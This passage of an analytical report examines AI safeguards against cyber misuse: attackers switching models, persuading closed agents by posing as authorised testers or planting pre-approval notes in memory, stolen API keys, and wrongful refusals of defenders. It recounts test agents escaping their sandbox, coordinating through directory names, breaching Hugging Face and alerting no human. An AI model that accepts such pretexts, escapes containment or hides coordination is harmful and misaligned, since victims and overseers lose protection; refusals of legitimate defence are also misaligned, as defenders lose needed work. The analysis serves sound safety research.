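Restoring the lost skill would be harder than removing refusals, which only uncovers an ability that is already there, because someone would have to teach Kimi K3.1 Pro what it missed. It would probably need little teaching, since it already solves most of the tasks and has all the general programming skill that exploits depend on. Practice on hacking tasks can also be very effective, as it was for GLM-5.3.

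Retraining a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a large cluster of processors, people who know how to use it, and a supply of practice tasks. The expense would put off most criminals, but a state or a well-funded company could manage it. A direct test would be to train the released model on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and record what it costs to get back to 90.5%.

Most attackers would have no reason to bother, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scores higher than the released Kimi on Moonshot's own test, and anyone can download it. Removing the data would hold attackers back for longer if the other leading open-weight developers did the same, since a blocked user needs only one good unfiltered model.

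## Recorded attacks and the models the attackers chose

Tests can estimate how well an attacker would do with each kind of agent, but they can't show what people do after a refusal or a ban. The formula for attacks prevented includes this behavior as s, the share of blocked users who switch to an open agent. The best evidence on s comes from real attacks in which investigators recovered the attacker's files and could see which models the attacker tried and which one carried out the attack. Only a few cases are that detailed, and nearly all of them involve hacking.

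### One hacker with several agents

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case that comes close to a natural experiment. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, known online as knaithe, had set up Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes Agent with DeepSeek, and a fourth tool that could run several other Chinese models. Because one person had all four, differences in skill or motive between attackers can't explain which agent carried out the attacks.

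The hacker chose DeepSeek in Hermes for autonomous attacks. Unit 42 recovered one such session, from 7 May, in which the agent received an initial task and then selected its own targets. It first targeted a tool for building AI applications, found one vulnerable installation and failed to break in. It then moved to a more widely used automation program, checked about 40 of the 25,209 installations it had found in China, and identified three with vulnerable versions, but couldn't break into those either. The hacker's confirmed successes, stealing data from three organisations and taking control of 11 other systems, came from manual work with conventional tools.

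There is less evidence about the Western tools. The Claude Code history has ten entries over three sessions: connection tests, checks of which model was running, and one request to install a software package. So there is no record of Claude refusing to attack anything. The hacker had given Codex full access to the folders that held exploit code, but the Codex chat logs are missing. Unit 42 notes that these folders match the successful campaigns, so a closed agent may have helped with some of the manual thefts. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. It also said that before Unit 42 shared its findings, continued attempts had led it to disable an account it believes is linked to the campaign.

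Unit 42 judges that the Western providers' controls "likely" made their models less useful for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the hacker to the most permissive model. But it also says the hacker's light use of Claude Code and Codex is consistent with comparing products. Convenience may also have influenced the choice, since the hacker reached both Western tools through a third-party proxy and DeepSeek directly. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states without qualification that Western platforms refused the offensive tasks. OpenAI confirmed some refusals, but nothing in the recovered Claude logs supports the statement.

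Hermes also sent its requests to DeepSeek's own servers rather than to a copy the hacker hosted, so the company could read them and close the account, as OpenAI did. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the hacker used the model as an ordinary customer and could have done so even if the weights had been secret. The case is therefore better evidence that attackers move to more permissive providers than that public weights defeat safeguards. It resembles the problem of competitors' models that Williams and colleagues described. If DeepSeek had been stricter, the hacker might have turned to another host or a private machine, and only then would the public weights have mattered.

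The session failed because of how the targets were set up, and Unit 42 thinks the attempts came close to succeeding, so the failure doesn't show that DeepSeek was a bad tool. A closed agent would have met the same obstacles, though a better one might have found another way in.

### Switching after a refusal

A clearer case of switching became public in November. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (2026) describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and government emergency services. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a flaw. Several asked for proof that the work was legal and stopped when the operator didn't provide any. Chinese commercial open-source models also refused, and explained hacking laws to the operator.

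The operator then switched to running "abliterated" models locally. These are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. This is the full substitution that critics of safeguards predict, since the models ran on private hardware with no provider monitoring them. Acronis found that the local models were less effective and short of computing power, and that the agents made the operator's job harder by producing a lot of output and many mistakes. The operator had told the agents to work without asking questions, so they made some poor decisions on their own, such as skipping a Honduran military base as out of scope.

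Even so, the operator broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical and personal data. The refusals probably reduced the damage, but it was still considerable. Commercial models refused only part of the work and had already helped with the infrastructure. Williams and colleagues expected criminals to combine models in this way.

Another attacker switched models with much less effort. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied logs that AI tools leave on users' computers. One set belonged to a Spanish-speaking attacker who had built an agent in OpenClaw to steal cryptocurrency through small apps that run inside Telegram. The first model refused to look for weaknesses in an app. The attacker argued with it for a long time, then changed to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. At least once, the agent copied a database with over 1,300 users and several hundred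 wallet records and prepared a withdrawal.

In that case, the safeguard seems only to have delayed the attacker. The targets may explain the difference between the two cases. The Telegram apps had basic flaws that a modest model could find, while the operator in Taiwan was trying to manage campaigns against hundreds of large organisations with too little hardware. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models lag further behind on whole attacks than on separate tasks.

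### Two government intrusions with unknown models

The best-known attack with open scaffolds is much harder to interpret. Between 1 and 4 July 2026, attackers used Hermes Agent and OpenClaw together against Taiwan's government. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), the agents started from a single government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that they then scanned a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files.

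Accounts differ on how independently the agents acted. Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and stressed how much work it takes to build such a system. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the affected bodies successfully "handled" the attacks.

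Nobody has publicly identified the model. CyberScoop refers to open-source AI models but names only Hermes and OpenClaw, which are scaffolds that can also run closed models. According to Dream, the attackers got past the model's guardrails by presenting the operation as authorised security testing. They wouldn't have needed to do this with an abliterated model, which has had its refusals removed, so they probably used one that still had them. That model could be closed or open-weight, so the attack isn't evidence that open-weight models replaced closed ones.

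Tenable's findings suggest that attackers may not need the strongest model. Tenable found the methods familiar, including guessing weak passwords, and thinks the new element was how quickly agents applied them to many systems at once. It also compared the Taiwan attackers with knaithe and with a third, unconnected attacker who extorted database owners. All three had strikingly similar abilities, which Tenable attributes to their use of the same free tools. If that is right, the free scaffolds account for much of the attackers' ability, and safeguards on closed models don't affect those scaffolds.

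It is also unclear which model was used in an intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry that month. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) doesn't name one. The researchers found three folders that the attacker had left open on a server in Hong Kong. The attacker had compromised several ministry systems and was running Hermes with approval prompts switched off. According to its logs, the agent looked for ways to gain more control and listed files, including personnel records. When the researchers warned the Thai authorities on 15 July, there was no evidence that any of the files had left the network. The researchers couldn't tell how the attacker first got in.

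### Attackers who persuaded closed agents

Several of the most serious recorded attacks used closed agents despite their safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the practical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

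Claude also made mistakes. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its results. Agents' mistakes therefore affect attackers who use commercial models as well as those who switch to open-weight ones, although the operator in Taiwan seems to have encountered more of them.

A few months later, another attacker used Claude to break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. TrendAI, the research group at the security company Trend Micro, reports in *Vibe Hacking* that Claude often refused when the attacker named a government target. After repeated attempts, the attacker got past the refusals by describing the job as an authorised exercise. The attacker broke into all six bodies within nine days, so the refusals can't have caused much delay. In some other attempts,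 the victims' own security stopped the attacker, whether or not Claude had helped with the attack. TrendAI found a second group using agents against Brazilian financial companies in April but couldn't identify the model.

Talos found this kind of persuasion in most of the logs it studied. Attackers said they owned the equipment or were in a contest or a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and the models usually accepted this without proof. Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". It found exceptions, mostly among people with little skill. When one novice asked for a test of a company's systems, the model required proof of permission. At other times, repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was enough.

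The share of people a safeguard blocks therefore depends partly on how willing they are to lie and keep trying. The operator in Taiwan didn't supply proof of authorisation and got no help from commercial models. Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter would have worked, but the Mexican and Talos cases suggest it might have, at least with the models of the time.

Newer safeguards may be harder to bypass. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, the models with its strictest controls. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months by the end of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

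Someone whom Fable's classifiers stop can also switch to Opus, and may lose less by doing so than by moving to an open-weight model on a home computer.

### What detection and bans achieved

Refusals did not stop the 2025 espionage campaign, but Anthropic says its monitoring eventually detected it in mid-September because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers. No provider could have detected the activity or banned the accounts if the group had self-hosted an open-weight model.

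Refusals can backfire by driving attackers away from monitoring only if the monitoring is good. In the cases that Anthropic describes in 2026, it often wasn't fast enough to prevent serious thefts:

| Misuser | What happened before Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
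| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and data on about 200 client organisations from another company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Targeted about 50 organisations, and took student data from one company and citizens' records from a government agency |

Speed is a large part of the problem. In one breach, ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and in another they gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation is too slow to stop such breaches, but it can protect later targets and help current victims repair the damage and prepare for extortion.

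Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, so such bans are common. But no one knows how many people the bans protected from later attacks. The number of bans is a poor measure of this because one person may have held several accounts, some owners may never have managed to harm anyone, and a ban has little effect on someone who can get another account the same day.

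### Stolen accounts

Many attackers get another account, and some steal one. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with API keys, which are long passwords that identify the customer to Anthropic's servers. Anyone who has a key can use the model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

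Criminals also buy stolen access through resellers, some of whom cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' account details.

This trade is some evidence that open-weight agents are an inferior substitute for closed ones, since these attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model for free but chose to steal or buy access to a closed one. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach a pre-release Claude model. But an attacker might prefer a stolen Claude account even if an open-weight model were just as good, because the account also provides free computing power, requires no hardware setup, and makes the attack look like the work of the account's owner.

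The formula for attacks prevented left out stolen accounts. If 120 of the 600 blocked people in the invented example return with stolen accounts and succeed as often as if nobody had blocked them, the safeguards prevent about 33 attacks instead of 41. The loss is smaller if refusals and classifiers still catch some of what these people do, because those safeguards apply to stolen accounts too. Identity checks don't help, because the developer has checked the identity of the account's real owner.

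### Why Chinese groups prefer DeepSeek

Chinese state-affiliated hackers' choice of models is informative because they are among the people best able to run their own. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated news story from August 2026, reports the findings of TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company that obtained scripts and logs from several groups. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that DeepSeek is the hackers' first choice because it is fairly powerful and has very weak guardrails against hacking. Western models are also in demand, but getting past their guardrails takes much more effort.

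This supports Unit 42's guess about knaithe. If Li is right, the safeguards on American models influence which model attackers use. They haven't necessarily reduced the number of attacks, though. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and for developing malicious software. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, and it isn't clear how much DeepSeek contributed, since the researchers couldn't always identify the model. Still, the finding suggests that experienced hackers can get a lot of use out of a model well below the best.

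Price also matters to attackers. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open-weight models, and its researchers believed it cost too much for hackers to run. Moonshot had published the weights only a few weeks earlier, so there had been little time for such an attack to happen and be discovered. But if attackers do settle for cheaper models, the lag relevant to real attacks is longer than the lag measured with the best open-weight model.

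The same groups and their suppliers still use American models for some jobs. After breaking into a Taiwanese technology company, a group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 used Claude Code to move through the company's network, posing to Claude as an engineer doing security tests. CyCraft, another security company, found that a small Chinese firm selling hacking software had asked ChatGPT for help decrypting an employee's stolen messages during an attack on a Western think tank. The firm had about ten employees and sold to at least four hacking groups.

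The same attackers seem to use both open and closed models. They seem to choose DeepSeek, an open model, for routine work, and they seem to make the effort of deceiving a closed American model when they expect it to be worthwhile. A safeguard that adds an hour of persuasion would discourage them from using the American model for routine work, but it would have little effect on the work they consider worth the effort, which is probably more damaging.

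### Fraud, spam and other crimes

There are very few records of switching outside hacking. The nearest example, the theft of cryptocurrency through Telegram apps, also involved hacking. Records may be scarce because people committing other crimes have had less reason to switch.

Talos describes a man who was using a cloud-based AI tool to build a mailing system that held tens of millions of addresses and sent people misleading notices about accounts they had never opened. The model first objected that the plan was close to phishing. When the man claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of his website, the model withdrew its objection and generated an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists. A Russian-speaking fraudster used a simpler method, storing a note in the model's long-term memory that every target was approved in advance. The fraudster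 used the model to build a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency.

Refusals can also come too late. Another person in the Talos logs, who knew little about programming, asked for a tool to knock websites offline and said it was for testing a home network. The model supplied a working version and refused further help only when it became clear that the tool was controlling other people's televisions. By then nearly 2,000 of them had connected. The model kept refusing, and because this person couldn't maintain the tool alone, the refusals may still have limited the damage.

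Anthropic also reports that people have used its models for scams, influence operations, surveillance and weapons work. One case involved a network of fake dating apps. These cases show that people misuse closed agents for more than hacking, but they don't show what those people would do if a developer blocked them. If open agents are as close to closed ones in this kind of work as the capability tests suggest, many of these people could switch to open agents and get similar results.

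For terrorism, there are test results but no recorded case of a user switching to an open-weight model after a commercial one blocked them. In a pilot benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on abliterated open-weight models, according to a commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. This is expected, because abliteration is meant to remove guardrails, and it doesn't show how often terrorists use such models.

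### What the records leave out

Most of these cases became public because an attacker or an agent made a mistake.

| Case | Model | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, with signs of Codex use | Hermes accidentally made the hacker's own files public |
| Taiwan's government | Unknown | Dream found an archive online |
| Thailand's finance ministry | Unknown | Attacker left folders open |
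| Mexican government bodies | Claude | Attacker left a server exposed |
| Thefts through Telegram apps | Uncensored model, after another refused | Logs remained on a computer |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Claude | Anthropic detected it |

The developer of a closed agent can search its own records, but Anthropic points out that it can see only the use of Claude. Security researchers can find open agents, but mainly those with careless operators. An attacker who self-hosts a model and secures the server properly would appear in neither the developer's records nor the researchers' searches. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. If so, the best-run operations are probably missing from the public record.

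Most of the organisations that publish these cases also have something to sell. Unit 42 and Tenable both follow their findings with descriptions of their companies' products, which customers are more likely to buy if they fear autonomous attacks. Anthropic's reports show its own monitoring at work and cover the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The accounts may still be accurate, and Anthropic and Unit 42 both include facts that weaken their own stories, such as thefts that happened before a ban and an autonomous session that achieved nothing. But often there is only one source. OpenAI is the only source for its refusals to knaithe. According to Tenable, only Dream had published an analysis of the Taiwan archive, so the link to China rested on one company's work.

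Looking only at successful attacks also makes safeguards seem less effective than they are. In the invented example, people who get past the safeguards carry out 40 successful attacks with a closed agent, and people who are blocked carry out about 17 with an open one. Closed agents are used in 70% of these attacks, so someone studying them might conclude that the safeguards were useless, even though they prevented 41 others. If investigators discovered all of the closed-agent attacks but only a quarter of the open-agent ones, closed agents would account for about 90% of the known attacks.

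The bias is even worse for s. Someone who gives up after a refusal doesn't attack anyone, so investigators have no reason to examine that person's computer. The people they do examine went on to attack, which means those who were blocked had nearly always found another tool. The operator in Taiwan and the Telegram thief both switched, but that doesn't show that everyone does. The Talos logs are a partial exception because they include some people who never achieved much, but Talos doesn't report how many users gave up.

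The exchange between OpenAI and Unit 42 suggests a way to learn how often banned users switch to another model. OpenAI knew about a disabled account, and Unit 42 had files from attacks that the same person had apparently made with another company's model. Neither alone could have connected the account to the attacks. If developers, hosting companies and investigators routinely matched banned accounts to later attacks, they could estimate the minimum share of banned users who switch. The count would still miss people who switched undetected.

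## What safeguards cost defenders and other legitimate users

The fullest account of what a legitimate user did after a refusal comes from Hugging Face, which runs the best-known download site for open-weight models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. Commercial models refused to help its security team analyse the attack, so the team switched to an open-weight model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

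The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. OpenAI (2026) says it reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that protect its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal server that fetches packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and used its directory names to share discoveries with each other.

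Some agents then searched for ExploitGym solutions. On 10 July, one of them shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed online. The next day, agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, which let them read passwords and run their own commands. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The Center for AI Safety estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and that none alerted a human. Most already had the right answers but believed the grading software would also check how they had found them. It didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

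noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, ending on 13 July after the security team cut off network access. The agents reached five datasets of benchmark solutions, but Hugging Face found no changes to the models and packages it offers the public. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

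### The refused analysis

Hugging Face's team had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the team first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. noze reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

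The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in it. The team decoded the rest with GLM-5.2's help. Hugging Face says analysing the log with AI took hours instead of the usual days. Self-hosting also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which is a reason to choose an open-weight model even when commercial models don't refuse.

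The disclosure doesn't include how much time the team lost to refusals. Hugging Face probably lost less than most companies would have, because its business is hosting open-weight models and it already had the hardware and staff.

Commentators have concluded from this episode that safeguards can't tell a defender from an attacker, that they therefore help attackers, and that developers should drop them. Hugging Face asserts the first of these, but it also writes that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

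### How often models refuse legitimate security work

The best measurement of how often safeguards block defenders comes from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that the students sent to AI models. The models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

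The refusal rate varied widely by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (changing its settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, 18.9% of those about responding to an incident and none of those about analysing logs. Hugging Face was also analysing logs, but its logs were full of working attack code, so the name of a task does not reliably indicate whether a model will do it.

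Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But these words alone are a poor predictor of which individual requests a model will refuse. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals much better from a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning. Defensive work often closely resembles harmful material, and they concluded that models refuse whatever resembles it.

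Models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the statement of authorisation from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers also claim to be authorised, as many did in the recorded cases. Anyone can make that claim, so it is weak evidence, and a model that learns to distrust it will also refuse some honest users.

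These rates are a poor estimate for current products because the models date from 2024 and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. Newer figures are scarce, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still meet high refusal rates across the leading models. Refusals also affect people who aren't doing security work. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) complains that Claude Fable 5 wouldn't proofread the article and passed it to a weaker model.

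Refusals may hinder an agent more than a person, who can rephrase a request or do the job by hand. For example, an automated defender might have to analyse a malicious program and then harden the infected system. At the competition's refusal rates, it would avoid refusal at both steps only about 37% of the time, assuming refusals at the two steps were independent.

### Why providers accept wrongful refusals

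Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers aim to block everything in the most dangerous category, such as writing ransomware or evading antivirus software, because such work helps attackers far more than defenders. They also block high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as building exploits, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting it to people it trusts. They allow some low-risk work and are meant to allow benign work, including log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware.

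By that list, the refusals at Hugging Face were mistakes, but Anthropic knowingly accepts mistakes of this kind. Its cautious classifiers block some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Outside pressure may have encouraged this caution. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 after hearing of a jailbreak.

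Hugging Face is largely right that safeguards can't tell attackers from defenders, at least from the text of a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh how much each kind of request would contribute to an attack against how useful it is to defenders and how often honest users make it, instead of guessing at intent. That would make refusals more consistent, but models would still refuse some honest users.

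### Whether refusals help attackers

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* makes the critics' case most fully. It argues that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse, while most defenders depend on commercial models and lose time whenever one turns them down. Talos thinks the restrictions were once worth accepting because commercial models were much better, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now get little in return for the restrictions. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, sees the Hugging Face incident the same way, pointing out in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help the defenders, and an open model helped them.

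Ng's summary leaves out that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, which no outside criminal could have ordered. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The week's events showed the damage an agent can do with reduced safeguards and the trouble safeguards cause when they stop the wrong person, but they provide very little evidence of how much safeguards slow attackers who don't work at an AI company.

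Refusals favour attackers on balance only if they slow defenders more than attackers. Both groups can download GLM-5.2, and defenders may lose less by doing so. Hugging Face needed a model that could read and decode logs, and an open-weight model was good enough. Attackers who need new exploits need help with the work at which open-weight models trail most. The operator in Taiwan who switched to local models after refusals found the local models less effective.

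Defenders have other handicaps, however. Many can use only approved suppliers, some can't use Chinese models, and none can choose when an attack begins. An attacker can spend a month setting up a private model before starting, while a defender who hasn't prepared one has to do it during the emergency. The critics therefore seem to be right about unprepared defenders in particular.

### Whether developers should drop the safeguards

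Few of the critics want to remove safeguards entirely. Ng would keep refusals for clearly criminal requests. Talos wants safeguards too, but under the control of the organisation that uses the model. This works for a company running its own model, but a commercial provider can't give every customer that control, because some are criminals who would switch the safeguards off.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued after the incident that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and Anthropic partly agrees with it. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that only Fable could find, but Anthropic sees benefit in letting Fable find flaws that many other models can also find. The argument is strong in the Hugging Face case because GLM-5.2 could already analyse the logs, so refusing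 to do it withheld very little from attackers. It is much weaker for building exploits, where the best closed models are still well ahead.

### Trusted access

Providers have mainly answered the critics by checking who their users are. OpenAI announced a programme for this in February, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). After the incident, it added Hugging Face to the programme and urged other defenders to apply.

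OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares model responses, as of May, to a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Without trusted access, GPT-5.5 refuses, and may instead offer a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still won't run the exploit against a live address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, will. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

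Anthropic began more cautiously. In April it gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations while OpenAI was opening its programme to many more, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since October:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
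|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

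The lowest tier covers the work Hugging Face needed to do. Individuals prove their identity with a government document and perhaps a live photograph, and organisations also supply registration details. Anthropic also requires strong login protection, which matters because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that vetting won't prevent all misuse.

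The programmes differ in how far approval extends to a security company's customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes an OpenAI scheme that lets approved vendors build trusted access into what they sell. Anthropic normally limits approval to an organisation's own systems. A firm that works for clients needs separate permission for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts.

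### Who is left out

Small firms have the most trouble with the higher tiers. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a client reference or a sample of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the system to a bank's identity checks, which single out customers whose activity looks unusual. Penetration testers routinely attack systems as part of their job, which would be unusual for most other customers.

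Some foreign defenders also find it harder to get access because of where they are based. Anthropic said in October that it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to share access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These precautions are sensible because they help keep a hacking tool from hostile states, but hospitals and water companies in the same countries also need protection from attacks.

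Urgent cases are the hardest to accommodate. Even a quick identity check can take two days, while Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. On many accounts an administrator must also switch on access after approval, and approved users may still have some legitimate requests refused. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one, rather than rely on an exception process as their fallback.

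Safeguards can also delay trusted users' access to new abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked exploit creation when it launched Astra in September and promised to give trusted users wider access later.

### What wrongful refusals do to the calculation

In the earlier invented example, safeguards prevented attacks valued at about $2 million. Wrongful refusals could cancel out that benefit. Suppose 100,000 honest security workers each send 100 requests a year, models refuse 12.2% of them, as in the competition, and each refusal wastes two minutes of work worth $1 a minute. The refusals would cost about $2.4 million. If half of the workers get trusted access and it removes four-fifths of their refusals, the cost falls to about $1.5 million, plus whatever the workers spend on applying.

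This counts only wasted time. If Talos is right, slower defence also lets more attacks succeed. In the example, safeguards prevent 41 attacks and 59 still succeed, so slower defence would cancel the benefit if it increased successful attacks by about 70%. Once open agents catch up, safeguards prevent only 16 attacks and 84 succeed, so an increase of about 19% would be enough.

But slower defence also helps attackers who never try a closed agent. If those attackers carried out another 500 successful attacks, an increase of about 7% in successful attacks would cancel the benefit of safeguards, or about 3% after open agents catch up. This is the strongest form of the critics' argument, since safeguards restrain only some attackers while wrongful refusals can weaken the defence against all of them. Refusal counts don't measure the actual increase. It could be well below 3% if most refusals delay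 a defender by two minutes, and far above 3% for a company that gets locked out during an attack.

### Blocked defenders and open-weight models

Defenders can limit this damage by switching models, as Hugging Face did. Talos suggests several ways to do this, including software that detects a refusal and sends the same request to a model the company controls. The company can then keep using the stronger commercial model for most work and lose only some quality on the rest. How much wrongful refusals hurt defenders then depends on the same lag that determines how much a blocked criminal loses.

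When security customers switch to open-weight models, the provider they leave sees fewer examples of honest work that its classifiers block, which makes the classifiers harder to correct. Talos also recommends renting computing power from hosting companies that don't add refusals of their own. These companies provide the hardware that small security teams need, but they also provide it to criminals unless they vet their customers. Heavy-handed safeguards on closed agents could therefore help fund better open ones by sending honest customers to the businesses that make open-weight models easy to run.

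## What defenders did with the months before open models caught up

Defenders had almost five months between Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. The lasting value of the safeguards depends largely on what defenders fixed in that time.

### Mozilla's repairs

Mozilla has published the most detailed record, for its Firefox browser. The work started in February with Claude Opus 4.6, a commercially available model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. From the start, checking flaws took longer than finding them. While three researchers confirmed the first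 flaw before reporting it, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking it first.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla went on to build for itself. The system tells the model that a particular file contains a bug and instructs it to write a test that triggers the bug. It then runs the test, which filters out most false alarms before an engineer sees them. Earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be useful. Many copies of the agent run in parallel, and engineers remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug is, and write and test the fix.

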